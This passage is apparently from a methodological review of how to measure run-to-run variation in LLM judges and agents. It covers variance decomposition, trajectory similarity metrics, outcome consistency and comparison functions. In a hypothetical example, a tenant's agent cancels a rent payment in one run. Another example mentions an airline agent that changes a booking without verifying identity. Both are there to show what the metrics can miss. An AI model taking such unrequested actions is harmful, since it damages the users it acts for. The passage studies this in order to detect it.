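Scores from an old judge and a new one can't always be put on the same scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that if the two judges rank a pair of items in opposite orders, no single conversion can restore the old order. It recommends testing each new judge on a fixed set of items before using it. If the scores have only shifted by a constant, the researcher can adjust for that. If the order has changed, the old material needs rescoring, and if the new judge can no longer tell the items apart, it shouldn't be used. For a study of variation,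 the fixed set should include some pairs that are clearly equivalent, some that are clearly different and some that are borderline.

Judges that agree may still share mistakes. Han and Kim found that judges disagreed with the human vote on the same contests far more often than they would if their errors were independent. However, each contest had only one human vote, so some of these shared disagreements may reflect odd votes rather than mistakes by the judges.

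Agreement between judges can also hide an ambiguity in the grading rules. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models and three human examiners graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The models agreed with one another more than the examiners did, mainly because of three answers on a point the grading rules didn't cover. Without those three, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. The examiners' disagreement was a sign that the rules were incomplete, and a panel of models alone would have shown less of it.

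### Separating judge noise from variation between runs

Instead of choosing one judge, a researcher can have several judges score every run, several times each. This is a crossed design. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains how to analyze such data with generalizability theory, a method that divides the variance in scores among its sources. For the runs of one task, the sources are:

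- real differences between the runs, which the study is trying to measure;
- differences in strictness between judges, which have no effect on the spread if every judge scores every run;
- the run-by-judge interaction, which arises when judges prefer different runs;
- noise between repeated calls to the same judge.

If J judges score each run R times, the expected variance of the runs' average scores is

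V_runs + V_interaction / J + V_calls / (J × R)

Suppose the interaction has a variance of 0.20 and the noise between calls has a variance of 0.36, about the level in Yagubyan's study. Using one judge and one call per run adds 0.56 to the true variance between runs. Making nine calls per run to that judge lowers the added variance to 0.24, and splitting the nine calls evenly among three judges lowers it to 0.11.

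*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing whole systems. If judges favor different systems, adding test items doesn't help, and only adding judges does. It also explains that each judge must be called more than once to separate these differences in preference from noise.

A single call per judge is still enough to estimate the variation between runs. *CyclicJudge* (2026) gives the method, a standard analysis of variance. Suppose two judges score three runs:

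| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Judge B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Run's average | 7 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

1. The variance of the three run averages is 0.75. Multiplying it by the number of judges gives 1.5.
2. Each score leaves a residual once we subtract its run's average and its judge's average and add back the overall average. The squared residuals add up to 1.0. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (2 − 1) gives 0.5.
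3. Subtracting 0.5 from 1.5 and dividing by the number of judges gives an estimated variance between runs of 0.5.

Either judge's scores alone would have given a variance of 1.0, twice as much. With real data, you would need many more runs, since an estimate from three is very rough. If the result is negative, the data show no variation beyond the judges' noise.

For judges that give yes-or-no verdicts on pairs, the equivalent is a majority vote over repeated calls. If errors are independent between calls, a majority of three reduces s from 0.15 to 0.06 and m from 0.10 to 0.03. A true disagreement rate of 0.10 is then measured as 0.15 instead of 0.225. But if the judge makes the same mistake on every call, voting changes nothing. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes added little when errors were correlated.

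Rewording the judge's prompt can expose some of these repeated errors. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions and two judges, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests judges with smaller changes, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* scores each of 210 responses under three phrasings of the scoring instruction. When it simulated a judge that always gave a response the same score under a given phrasing, this design gave an average reliability of 0.865, while repeating the same prompt would have given 1.000.

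Using judges from different companies helps only if each is reasonably good. Han and Kim tested a rule that accepts a conclusion only when two cheap judges from different providers both reach it. The accepted conclusions matched the human ones 10 percentage points more often than a single judge's did. The gain came from filtering out one poor judge. When that judge was one of the two, the rule accepted a conclusion for only 35% of the comparisons.

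### Grouping that tolerates wrong comparisons

Calculating entropy requires sorting the runs into groups, and a single wrong verdict can split a group. Suppose the judge wrongly marks runs 1 and 2 as different, though both are among the five runs that advise the tenant to keep paying. Software that compares each new run only with the first member of a group would put run 2 in a group of its own. But the judge has also matched both runs with runs 3, 4 and 5, which is good evidence that runs 1 and 2 belong together.

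Liu's method, *semantic spectral entropy*, uses this kind of evidence:

1. The judge compares every pair of texts, and the software fills a table with 1 for equivalent and 0 for different.
2. The software treats the table as a network in which each 1 is a link between two texts.
3. It subtracts the table from another that has each text's number of links on the diagonal, and computes the first K eigenvectors of the result, where K is the number of groups. These give every text K coordinates, and texts with links to the same neighbors tend to get similar ones.
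4. It groups texts with similar coordinates and computes the entropy from the group sizes.

Liu proves that, under certain conditions, the error caused by the judge shrinks to zero as the number of texts, n, grows. With a fixed number of groups of similar size, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The error from sampling a limited number of runs shrinks more slowly, at roughly 1/√n. With enough runs, limited sampling should therefore cause more error than the judge's random mistakes.

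The simulations used 30, 50 or 70 sentences listing an invented man's hobbies in different orders. Two sentences were equivalent if they listed the same hobbies. In one condition, the groups of equivalent sentences had the same proportions as the tenant's (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), so the true entropy was 1.03. Liu tested six inexpensive judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, which recognized 87% of equivalent pairs and wrongly judged 7% of different pairs equivalent. With 30 sentences in this condition, its average error was 0.06, compared with 0.22 for Ministral-3B, which judged 77% of different pairs equivalent, and 0.36 for a Llama model, which recognized only 17% of equivalent pairs.

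Errors were generally small when the rate at which the judge recognized equivalent pairs was more than about 0.4 higher than the rate at which it merged different pairs. The difference between these rates is 1 − m − s, the denominator of the correction for the disagreement rate. For a judge with s = 0.15 and m = 0.10, the difference is 0.75, well above the threshold. However, the threshold comes from simple lists of hobbies and may be different for long advice.

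The method also needs more data than most studies collect. The smallest simulation had 30 texts, which make 435 pairs, and ten runs may provide too few links to outweigh the errors. The researcher must supply the number of groups, which Liu suggests estimating by cross-validation, testing how well each possible number predicts the judge's verdicts. Liu acknowledges that replies that agree on some points and differ on others remain a problem.

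The guarantee assumes that the judge's errors are random across pairs. If the judge instead treats "repair and deduct" as a way of withholding rent, it will merge all six pairs formed by the tenant's three "withhold" replies and two "repair and deduct" replies. The five replies will then look like one consistent group in the table, and the entropy will fall from 1.03 to 0.69. Asking the same judge again won't help, but a person who reads a few of the merged pairs should notice the mistake quickly.

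## Comparing the action sequences of agents

Comparing an agent's closing messages is a poor way to tell whether two runs did the same thing. Yagubyan found in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) that repeated runs of one office task ended with identical messages less than 5% of the time, even when the agent had called the same tools in the same order. Studies of agents therefore usually compare trajectories, the sequences of actions taken in each run.

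### Turning a run into a sequence

The log of a run usually contains the model's reasoning, every tool call with its arguments (the values the agent fills in, such as the recipient of an email), the tool outputs, and any messages to the user. Most trajectory measures keep only the sequence of action types. A call that emails the landlord about the boiler becomes "email", and the whole run might become "look up, email".

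Reducing each action to its type removes a lot of harmless variation, since two emails with different greetings become the same action. It also removes the content, so an email asking for a repair and an email announcing that the tenant will stop paying rent are both recorded as "email".

The choice of action types also affects how similar two runs look. If an agent works only through a command line, every step is "run a command", so any two runs of the same length look identical. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) avoids this by sorting commands into searching for files, viewing them, editing them and running tests, and leaving the rest uncategorized. Finer categories make action sequences look less alike, because splitting a type in two can remove matches but never add them.

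### Measures for a pair of runs

Each of the usual measures compares two runs, and averaging over all pairs gives the summary score.

*Action-set overlap* is the number of action types that both runs used, divided by the number that at least one of them used. It ignores order and repetition, so a run that sends one email can overlap completely with a run that sends thirty.

*Frequency similarity* compares how large a share of each run every action type makes up. If p and q are the shares in the two runs, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is

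JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H is the entropy with base-2 logarithms. The divergence is 0 when the shares are the same and 1 when the runs have no action type in common, and the similarity is one minus the divergence. This measure ignores order too. It also ignores length, so "search, read" matches "search, read, search, read" perfectly.

*Edit similarity* takes order into account. The edit distance (or Levenshtein distance) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity. For example, "search, read, edit, test" and "search, edit, read, test" have identical action frequencies, but turning one into the other takes two replacements, so their edit similarity is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5.

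All three measures can miss the most important difference between two runs. Suppose two runs each list the files in a folder and delete one, but one deletes an old draft and the other deletes the signed lease. Both action sequences are "list, delete", so the runs score 1 on all three.

*Argument overlap* can detect this. Yagubyan lines up the runs step by step and, at each step, divides the number of arguments that have the same name and value in both calls by the number of distinct arguments across the two calls. The two deletions share no arguments, so they score 0. But because values must match exactly, the score doesn't reflect how much they differ. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but different bodies share two of four distinct arguments and score 0.5, whether the second body changes only the greeting or threatens to withhold the rent.

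The *first point of divergence* is the earliest step at which two runs take different actions. It does not measure how different the runs end up.

Three runs by the tenant's agent show how these measures can conflict. In run 1, the agent looks up the law and then emails the landlord. In run 2, it emails the landlord first and then looks up the law. In run 3, it takes the same two steps as in run 1, in the same order, and then cancels the rent payment.

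| Measure | Runs 1 and 2 | Runs 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Action-set overlap | 1 | 0.67 |
| Frequency similarity | 1 | 0.81 |
| Edit similarity | 0 | 0.67 |
| Argument overlap | 0 | 1 |
| First point of divergence | Step 1 | Step 3 |

Edit similarity and argument overlap are both higher between runs 1 and 3 than between runs 1 and 2, even though run 3 is the dangerous one. Runs 1 and 3 even get a perfect score on argument overlap, because it compares only the steps that both runs reached, and run 1 had no third step. Action-set overlap and frequency similarity do better here, but only because the harmful action happens to be a type that run 1 never used.

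The longer two runs are, the less a harmful action in one of them lowers their edit similarity. If two runs match for 49 steps and one of them then cancels the rent payment, their similarity is 0.98.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues computed frequency and edit similarity for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent handles requests from a simulated customer.

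Frequency similarity was substantially higher than edit similarity. The team calls this a "what but not when" pattern, meaning that agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary the order. They see it as a sign of weak planning.

The evidence for that reading is weaker than it looks, because the formulas guarantee the direction of the gap. Every action without a counterpart in the other run requires at least one edit, and differences in order and length can add more, while the frequency measure ignores both. Under the paper's definitions, the frequency similarity of two runs can never be lower than their edit similarity. The size of the gap is still informative, but it doesn't reflect order alone. For example, "search, read" and "search, read, search, read" have a frequency similarity of 1 and an edit similarity of 0.5, even though the second run only repeats the first. The team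 also found that the number of steps varied a good deal on GAIA, so differences in length may account for part of the gap there.

They also measured how much resource use varied between runs. For each resource, such as time or money, they divided the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They averaged these ratios and converted the result to a score between 0 and 1 with exp(−average), so an average of 0.5 gives a score of 0.61. Scores were noticeably lower on GAIA than on τ-bench.

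Their *outcome consistency* measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails, instead of how similar its actions are. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². With five runs, the score is 1 for five successes or none, 0.36 for four or one, and 0.04 for three or two. An agent that always fails therefore gets the maximum score. The team designed it this way to make the measure independent of accuracy, so the score should always be reported with the success rate. On GAIA, some models became more consistent as the tasks got harder, which the team thinks is probably because they failed more reliably.

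Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and newer ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

Five runs also make erratic agents look somewhat steadier than they are. An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but its average score over sets of five runs is 0.2, because chance produces some lopsided sets.

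Outcome consistency requires someone to label each run as a success or a failure, so it can't be measured for a task like the tenant's. Frequency and edit similarity need no labels, but a low score on them isn't necessarily a fault. Rabanser's team points out that an agent that can take several routes may handle obstacles better. They advise leaving trajectory consistency out of the overall score and using it only for diagnosis where varied approaches are welcome, as in open-ended creative work. They consider it more valuable where someone has to audit the process.

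### Same tools, different arguments

Yagubyan gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 19 office tasks, such as finding a free hour in a calendar and booking a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so differences between runs had to come from the model.

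Edit similarity averaged 0.87 and argument overlap averaged 0.69. Edit similarity was lowest for Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.71, and highest for GPT-4.1 mini, at 0.92. Four deliberately vague tasks, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", come closest to open-ended work. On these, edit similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.89 on the other tasks, and argument overlap was 0.52, compared with 0.72.

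The 0.69 figure combines trivial and serious differences. Exact matching treats "Alice" and "alice" as different values, and almost any two email bodies will differ somewhere. Argument overlap also falls when an agent calls a different tool, as Yagubyan acknowledges, so it doesn't measure differences in arguments alone.

Yagubyan tested whether consistency is related to correctness by scoring every run as correct or incorrect and splitting the combinations of model and task at the median edit similarity. Runs in the more consistent half were correct 90.2% of the time, versus 61.2% in the less consistent half. Argument overlap had no significant relationship with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that varying the arguments is harmless and that edit similarity can be used as a proxy for reliability when there are no labels.

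Both conclusions depend heavily on how the paper defines correctness. To count as correct, a run had to call every required tool. Skipping one made the run incorrect and also lowered its edit similarity to runs that called the tool, so part of the link between similarity and correctness follows from the definition. The paper checked arguments less strictly. In one task, the email had to go to Alice and mention "3pm", so an email that did both but added a false statement would still pass. This makes differences in arguments more likely to look harmless.

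### Agents that repeat a wrong path

The paper also says the link with correctness shows that consistent agents aren't merely "consistently wrong", but an average can't show this. About one run in ten in the more consistent half was incorrect, and the paper doesn't report how many of those errors recurred across all ten runs of a task.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) provides a better test. Four models each attempted 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in all. The questions require combining facts from more than one passage, and the agents could search for documents, retrieve one or give a final answer. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs contained at most two different action sequences, and inconsistent if they contained four or more.

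| Model | Accuracy when consistent | Accuracy when inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% |

These averages agree with Yagubyan's result. But easy questions tend to produce both consistent runs and correct answers, so Mehta also grouped the questions by difficulty. The four models together answered the 36 hard questions correctly less than 40% of the time. Counting each model's runs on one question as one case gives 144 hard cases. The runs were consistent in 61 of these, and in 52 of those 61 (85%) the majority answer was scored as wrong.

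Mehta selected the hard questions for their low accuracy, so a large share of wrong answers was inevitable. One annotator also judged that about 30% of the 52 answers marked wrong were correct but in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 of the 61 consistent cases wrong.

Even so, agents repeat a wrong path often enough to matter. Each model was consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the 200 questions. On the hard questions, consistency was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Under the main scoring rule, consistent cases were 4 to 6 percentage points less accurate for three models and 9 points more accurate for GPT-5. Under a more lenient rule, they were 9 to 16 points more accurate for all four models. Yagubyan's claim therefore doesn't hold for agents in general. It might hold for short office tasks, most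 of which the models got right, but the published figures don't establish that.

Repeated runs may miss a larger share of a model's errors when the model is more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest different action sequences per question, and 61% of its errors were on questions where it was consistent. Llama had the most, and 25% of its errors were on questions where it was consistent.

This also limits what extra runs can fix. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. According to Mehta, an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path, so the runs make the same errors and voting can't remove them.

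A configuration problem initially made Gemini 3 Pro look almost perfectly consistent. At a temperature of 0.7, it produced the same action sequence in more than 99% of runs. The service applied the temperature properly only after Mehta also set top-p to 0.95.

### Where runs first diverge

In Yagubyan's data, 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps. Yagubyan recommends comparing only an agent's first two tool calls with those of a reference run, as a low-overhead way to catch unusual behavior. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so most of the places where runs could diverge were in the first two steps.

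The pattern varies between models on Mehta's questions, where runs averaged four to five steps. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Agreement at the second step also poorly predicted whether the majority answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) got similar results for the first action alone in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*. On customer-service tasks, the first action's average AUROC for predicting success was 0.54. The agent nearly always starts by messaging the customer, so the first action barely varies. Checking the first step or two can detect a run that starts strangely, but it would miss the tenant's third run, which matches the first run until it cancels the rent payment.

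### Predicting failure from whole trajectories

Bouchard and Chauhan tested whether agreement over the whole run does better. Five models attempted tasks from four sets of multi-step tool-use tasks, three of them in customer service. For each task, a model did one reference run at temperature zero and three more at 0.7. The researchers compared the reference with the other three by first action, action-set overlap, frequency similarity, edit similarity and agreement between the closing messages. They also showed pairs of complete transcripts to a judge, which decided whether the two runs reached the same result.

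| Basis of the score | Number of scores tried | Average AUROC of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 4 | 0.71 |
| The model's rating of its own run | 2 | 0.69 |
| Judge's comparison of results | 1 | 0.69 |
| Closing messages | 1 | 0.60 |

The last column shows the best score for each combination of model and task set, chosen after seeing the results. This favors the action scores, because there were four to choose from. Each individual AUROC was typically uncertain by about 0.10 either way, so the top three rows are too close to rank. Closing messages seem to be the weakest basis, plausibly because an agent's last message may not accurately describe what it did.

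Every kind of score failed in at least one setting. GPT-4o mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, and the judge's score had an AUROC of 0.34 on them, so more agreement between runs predicted failure. Qwen2.5-7B's runs also tended to agree more when they failed on airline tasks.

To find out why, the authors looked at pairs of failed runs separately. Across the customer-service tasks, the judge rated 95% of pairs of successful runs as equivalent, but only 40% of pairs of failed runs. The failed pairs had an average edit similarity of about 0.52, so the agents partly repeated their actions from one failed run to another. Qwen2.5-7B never solved 31 of its 50 airline tasks. Its edit similarity was 0.50 on those tasks and 0.46 on the ones it solved in some runs but not others, so the score hardly distinguished tasks it always failed from tasks it sometimes solved.

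The scores also include variation from the simulated customer. The customer was a model running at temperature zero, but its replies depend on what the agent writes, so a small difference in the agent's wording can change the rest of the conversation. In a test that kept the conversation fixed and resampled only GPT-4o mini's next action, the AUROC on airline tasks was at most 0.59. Much of the useful signal may therefore come from how differences build up over a conversation, though this was a single test with one model.

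### Consistency across different tasks

Banerjee and Raichura ask whether an agent approaches different tasks in the same way. Their Behavioral Consistency Metric works as follows:

1. Describe each run with 12 numbers, such as the number of steps, the share of steps that edit files and the share that produce errors.
2. Train a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the run solved its task.
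3. Use a method called SHAP to divide each prediction into the contributions of the 12 numbers.
4. Compute the average cosine similarity between the runs' lists of contributions.

They applied it to 9,191 existing software-repair runs by six agents, which used models from 2024 and early 2025. Comparing all of an agent's runs gives its consistency across tasks, and comparing only repeated attempts at the same task gives consistency within tasks.

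| Agent | Across tasks | Within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 405B | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Llama 70B | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Llama 8B | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The sixth agent, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 across tasks but had too few repeated attempts at the same task for a useful within-task score. The authors conclude that the Llama agents behave fairly similarly when they retry a task but have no stable approach from one task to the next.

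Only the right-hand column measures variation between runs of the same task. The left-hand column compares runs of different tasks, and an agent should change its approach when the task changes, so a low figure there is hard to interpret. Claude 3.7's attempts at the same task were less similar than its attempts at different tasks, which is odd because they should normally be at least as similar. This is probably because the within-task figure covers only the 60 tasks with three or more attempts, which may not be typical.

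The large gap between the Claude and Llama agents depends on the method. Comparing the 12 numbers directly, after putting them on a common scale, gave all six agents scores between 0.28 and 0.54, and the gap disappeared. The Llama agents also all ran inside the same agent software, so the comparison can't separate the model's effect from the software's.

The metric can't be used on a task without an answer key because the classifier needs labeled successes and failures. It also shares a weakness with outcome consistency. The paper notes that an agent that fails the same way on every task is perfectly consistent by this measure.

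### Different paths to the same result

Two runs can take different actions and produce the same result for the user, and making the actions more alike doesn't necessarily make the results more alike. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. One agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten.

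The team tried to make three smaller agents more repeatable by setting the temperature to zero and removing the rounding differences caused by batching. The number of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 19 or 20 for two agents but fell by 20 for the third. Outcomes still varied; OpenCUA, for example, succeeded in 26% of runs but solved only 18% of tasks all three times. Small differences in what appears on the screen are a plausible cause, since the randomness in the model had been removed.

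They also had each agent write one plan and reuse it in every run. Compared with the original random sampling, this helped OpenCUA, made almost no difference to another agent and gave mixed results for the third. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. With the success criteria spelled out, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. Some of the original failures were probably reasonable readings of a vague request that didn't match what the scoring program expected. On a task without an answer key, nobody could call those runs failures, but they would still count as variation.

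If the result matters more than the steps, it makes more sense to compare results directly. Bouchard and Chauhan use a judge that reads both transcripts and decides whether the runs ended in the same state and gave the same answer, ignoring retries, wording and the order of tool calls. They checked 1,365 of its verdicts against the databases that the agents had changed. The judge identified 93% of the equivalent pairs, and 88% of the pairs it labeled equivalent were correct. But the check covered only pairs in which at least one run had reached the correct state, so we don't know how well the judge can tell two different wrong results apart, which is a comparison that tasks without an answer key require.

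Software can sometimes group runs without a judge. The customer-service benchmark replays a run's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database and computes a hash of the result, a short code that almost certainly changes if any of the data change. It then compares this hash with that of the correct final state. A researcher without an answer key could instead compare the runs' hashes with one another. Runs with the same hash form a group, and the group sizes give the disagreement rate and entropy. Hash equality is transitive, so the order of processing can't affect the groups.

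Hashing the entire final state would be too strict for most open-ended tasks. The tenant's first two runs would get different hashes if their emails differed by one word or had different timestamps. The researcher has to choose which parts of the final state to compare, such as who received an email and whether the rent payment is still scheduled. By those two criteria, runs 1 and 2 are equivalent and run 3 differs from both, so two of the three pairs disagree. Edit similarity ranked the pairs in the opposite order.

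Comparing final states misses actions that left no trace in the data. An airline agent that changes the right booking without verifying the customer's identity leaves the database in the same state as one that checks first. Rabanser's team therefore had a model read the full record of each run to look for such violations.

Another option is to log every action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file, along with its relevant arguments. Comparing these logs of side effects ignores harmless differences in how the agent searched or read, but still reveals changes that the agent later reversed. If the tenant's agent cancels the rent payment and reinstates it the next day, the payment is scheduled in the final state, just as if the agent had never touched it. The log records the cancellation, which matters if the rent was due that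 day.

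## Do the scores match what people count as different?

A comparison function stands in for a person who reads two outputs and decides whether they differ in a way that matters. If its score measures inconsistency, it should rank pairs of outputs much as people do when they apply the same criterion. Rewording an output or changing its length should barely affect the score if the content stays the same. Changing content that the criterion covers should affect it a lot, even if only one word changes.

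If someone doubles the length of a reply to the tenant but keeps the advice, the distance between the two versions should be small, but if they replace "keep paying" with "stop paying", it should be large. Both checks are needed because a useless score that rates all pairs as identical would pass the first, and one that rates all pairs as different would pass the second.

### Why flagging wrong answers is a different test

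Most studies test whether a score flags wrong answers, and a perfect measure of variation would do only moderately well at that. Suppose a model answers 100 questions several times each. It gives the same right answer every time to 60 of them, the same wrong answer every time to 20, and varying wrong answers to the other 20. The true disagreement rate is zero for the first 80 questions and positive for the rest. When the questions are ranked by this rate, half of those the model gets wrong rank above all those it gets right, and the other half tie with them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score that also picked up something besides variation, such as how obscure a question is, could have a higher AUROC but would be a worse measure of variation.

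*Position*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty scores, similarly argues that most of them measure how far a model's outputs agree with one another, and so can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Even a good comparison function has this limit, because it should rate two phrasings of the same false claim as similar. The one that Hoche and colleagues trained gave a similarity of 0.975 to two phrasings of the claim that Paris is the capital of France, and 0.980 to two phrasings of the claim that Madrid is. Consistent judges can also disagree with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small judges that gave similar scores each time, but those scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings.

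### Ratings from 2,976 people

Wu and colleagues compared several measures with human ratings. They used 50 prompts from CoQA, the set of questions about supplied passages, and 50 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They excluded coding questions, requests for very long answers and a few other kinds of prompt from the chatbot conversations. Three small open models from 2024 (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B) each answered about a third of the prompts, ten times per prompt.

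This gave 4,500 pairs of replies to the same prompt, of which 2,938 were unique. The paper also gives a count of 756 unique pairs, but 2,938 fits the number of ratings better. The team recruited 2,976 people in the United States, and each rated five pairs on a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). For each pair, the team collected at least five ratings, dropped the highest and lowest, and averaged the rest.

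They then computed four standard similarity measures. BLEU and ROUGE count shared words and phrases. BERTScore matches tokens by their embeddings, as in the wargame study. USE is a general text encoder from 2018. The table shows the range of their Spearman correlations with the human ratings. This correlation is 1 if the measure ranks the pairs in the same order as the people did, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

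| Model | Prompts | Average reply length (tokens) | Correlations with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Reading questions | 19 | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| Llama | Reading questions | 19 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| Mistral | Reading questions | 49 | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| Gemma | Real prompts | 37 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| Llama | Real prompts | 46 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Mistral | Real prompts | 134 | 0.51 to 0.57 |

Across all models and prompts, the correlations with human judgments ranged from 0.71 for BERTScore to 0.75 for USE. For Gemma and Llama, all four measures matched those judgments much less closely on real prompts than on reading questions. Mistral's correlations were low on both.

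Reply length may explain part of this pattern. Mistral's answers to the reading questions were about as long as Llama's answers to real prompts, and the measures did no better on them. But each row covers only about 17 prompts, so other differences between the prompts or the models could be the cause.

Identical answers may also make the measures look better than they are. Short answers are often word for word the same, and any of these measures gives identical texts a perfect score. Wu's team left identical pairs out of the survey after a trial in which 17 of 20 people gave them the top rating, but they describe the correlations as covering all 4,500 pairs. If those include identical pairs, every correlation is higher as a result, probably most of all for short answers.

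The team also scored each reply by its average similarity to the other nine. On this test, USE had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, higher than semantic entropy or the other three measures. A formula combining 16 statistics of the model's token scores did about as well and can score a reply without comparing it with others. Unlike USE, it was fitted to the participants' ratings.

If both sets of scores were normally distributed, then even at a correlation of 0.80 the measure would rank about 20% of pairs of replies in the opposite order from people. At 0.60, it would reverse about 29% of them.

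Part of the success may also come from easy distinctions between prompts. Replies about where the first modern Olympics took place vary less than replies about how language models can help people in daily life, so a measure can do well across 100 prompts by separating questions with one answer from questions with many. A researcher studying the tenant's question has to distinguish between replies to the same prompt, and the overall correlation doesn't show how well the measures do that.

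The rating scale doesn't capture the tenant's criterion either, because it measures overall meaning. A rating of 2 means that two texts share some details but aren't equivalent. The instructions give the example of a sentence about birds flying out of a nest and another about birds flying into it. Similarly, "keep paying the rent" and "stop paying the rent" might get a 2, which is higher than the rating for two texts that only share a topic.

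For some prompts, people's ratings and USE scores differed widely, in both directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the consistency of replies to a request for some words about introversion at 0.77, while the USE score was 0.51. For a request for a unique dessert recipe, people's rating was 0.30 and the USE score was 0.63. The recipes presumably described different desserts in much the same format.

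The human ratings are somewhat noisy. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72, and Wu's team calculated it after dropping the highest and lowest ratings, which removes some of the disagreement. The team also warns that the findings may not hold for the closed models that most people use, or for longer replies, since the replies in the study averaged only 53 tokens.

### Changing the wording or the fact

Hoche's team tested existing comparison functions on pairs of answers that differed in controlled ways. The questions were factual, so a single fact determined whether two answers were equivalent. In one test, a language model replaced the key fact in a correct answer and kept the rest, so that the new answer credited *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin. In another, the team paired the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest.

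| How the answers differ | Same fact? | Existing comparison function | Its average score | Score from Hoche's trained function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key fact changed, other wording kept | No | General text encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Different fact, same last four words | No | A language model's internal state at the last token | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | Yes | Entailment model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
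| Full sentence and bare name | Yes | Entailment model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The general encoder gave the pairs of a full sentence and a bare name an average score of only 0.36. It therefore rated contradictory answers with similar wording as far more alike than matching answers in different forms.

These errors bias measurements in opposite directions. A model that always gives the same advice at varying length will tend to look inconsistent when scored with an entailment model, while one that reverses its advice within a fixed template will tend to look consistent when scored with a general encoder. Computing both scores on the same runs takes little extra work, and a large gap between them is a good reason to read the replies.

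Hoche's team trained their own function on sets of three answers to one question, two correct (A and B) and one incorrect (C). For each set, the training reduces this quantity:

max(0, similarity(A, C) − similarity(A, B) + 0.2)

If A has a similarity of 0.91 to the incorrect answer and 0.95 to the other correct answer, the loss is 0.16, and training widens the gap between the two similarities. The loss reaches zero once the similarity to the correct answer is higher by at least 0.2.

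The function flagged errors with an average AUROC of 0.759 when it was trained with wrong answers to the same question. The figure fell to 0.705 when the wrong answers came from other questions, probably because the function could tell the answers apart by topic alone. To train a similar function for the tenant's question, a researcher would need replies that share most of their wording but recommend different things, and replies that recommend the same thing in very different words. Someone would have to label these replies because the question has no answer key.

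The diagnostic test somewhat favors the trained function because the test pairs came from the same collection of questions as its training data, though from a different part. The function's averages for contradictory answers (0.45) and for a sentence paired with a bare name (0.57) are close to 0.5, the team's cutoff for grouping, so some individual pairs must be easy to misclassify.

The improvement in 120 of 126 settings is harder to interpret as a gain in measuring variation, because the test was how well the scores flag wrong answers. On that test, the new function raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73, and the highest AUROC was 0.76. Nobody compared the new scores with human ratings of similarity. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 improved the AUROC of count-based entropy from 0.72 to 0.75, but people might draw the line between "same" and "different" at a different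 cutoff.

### Comparing groups with a person's groups

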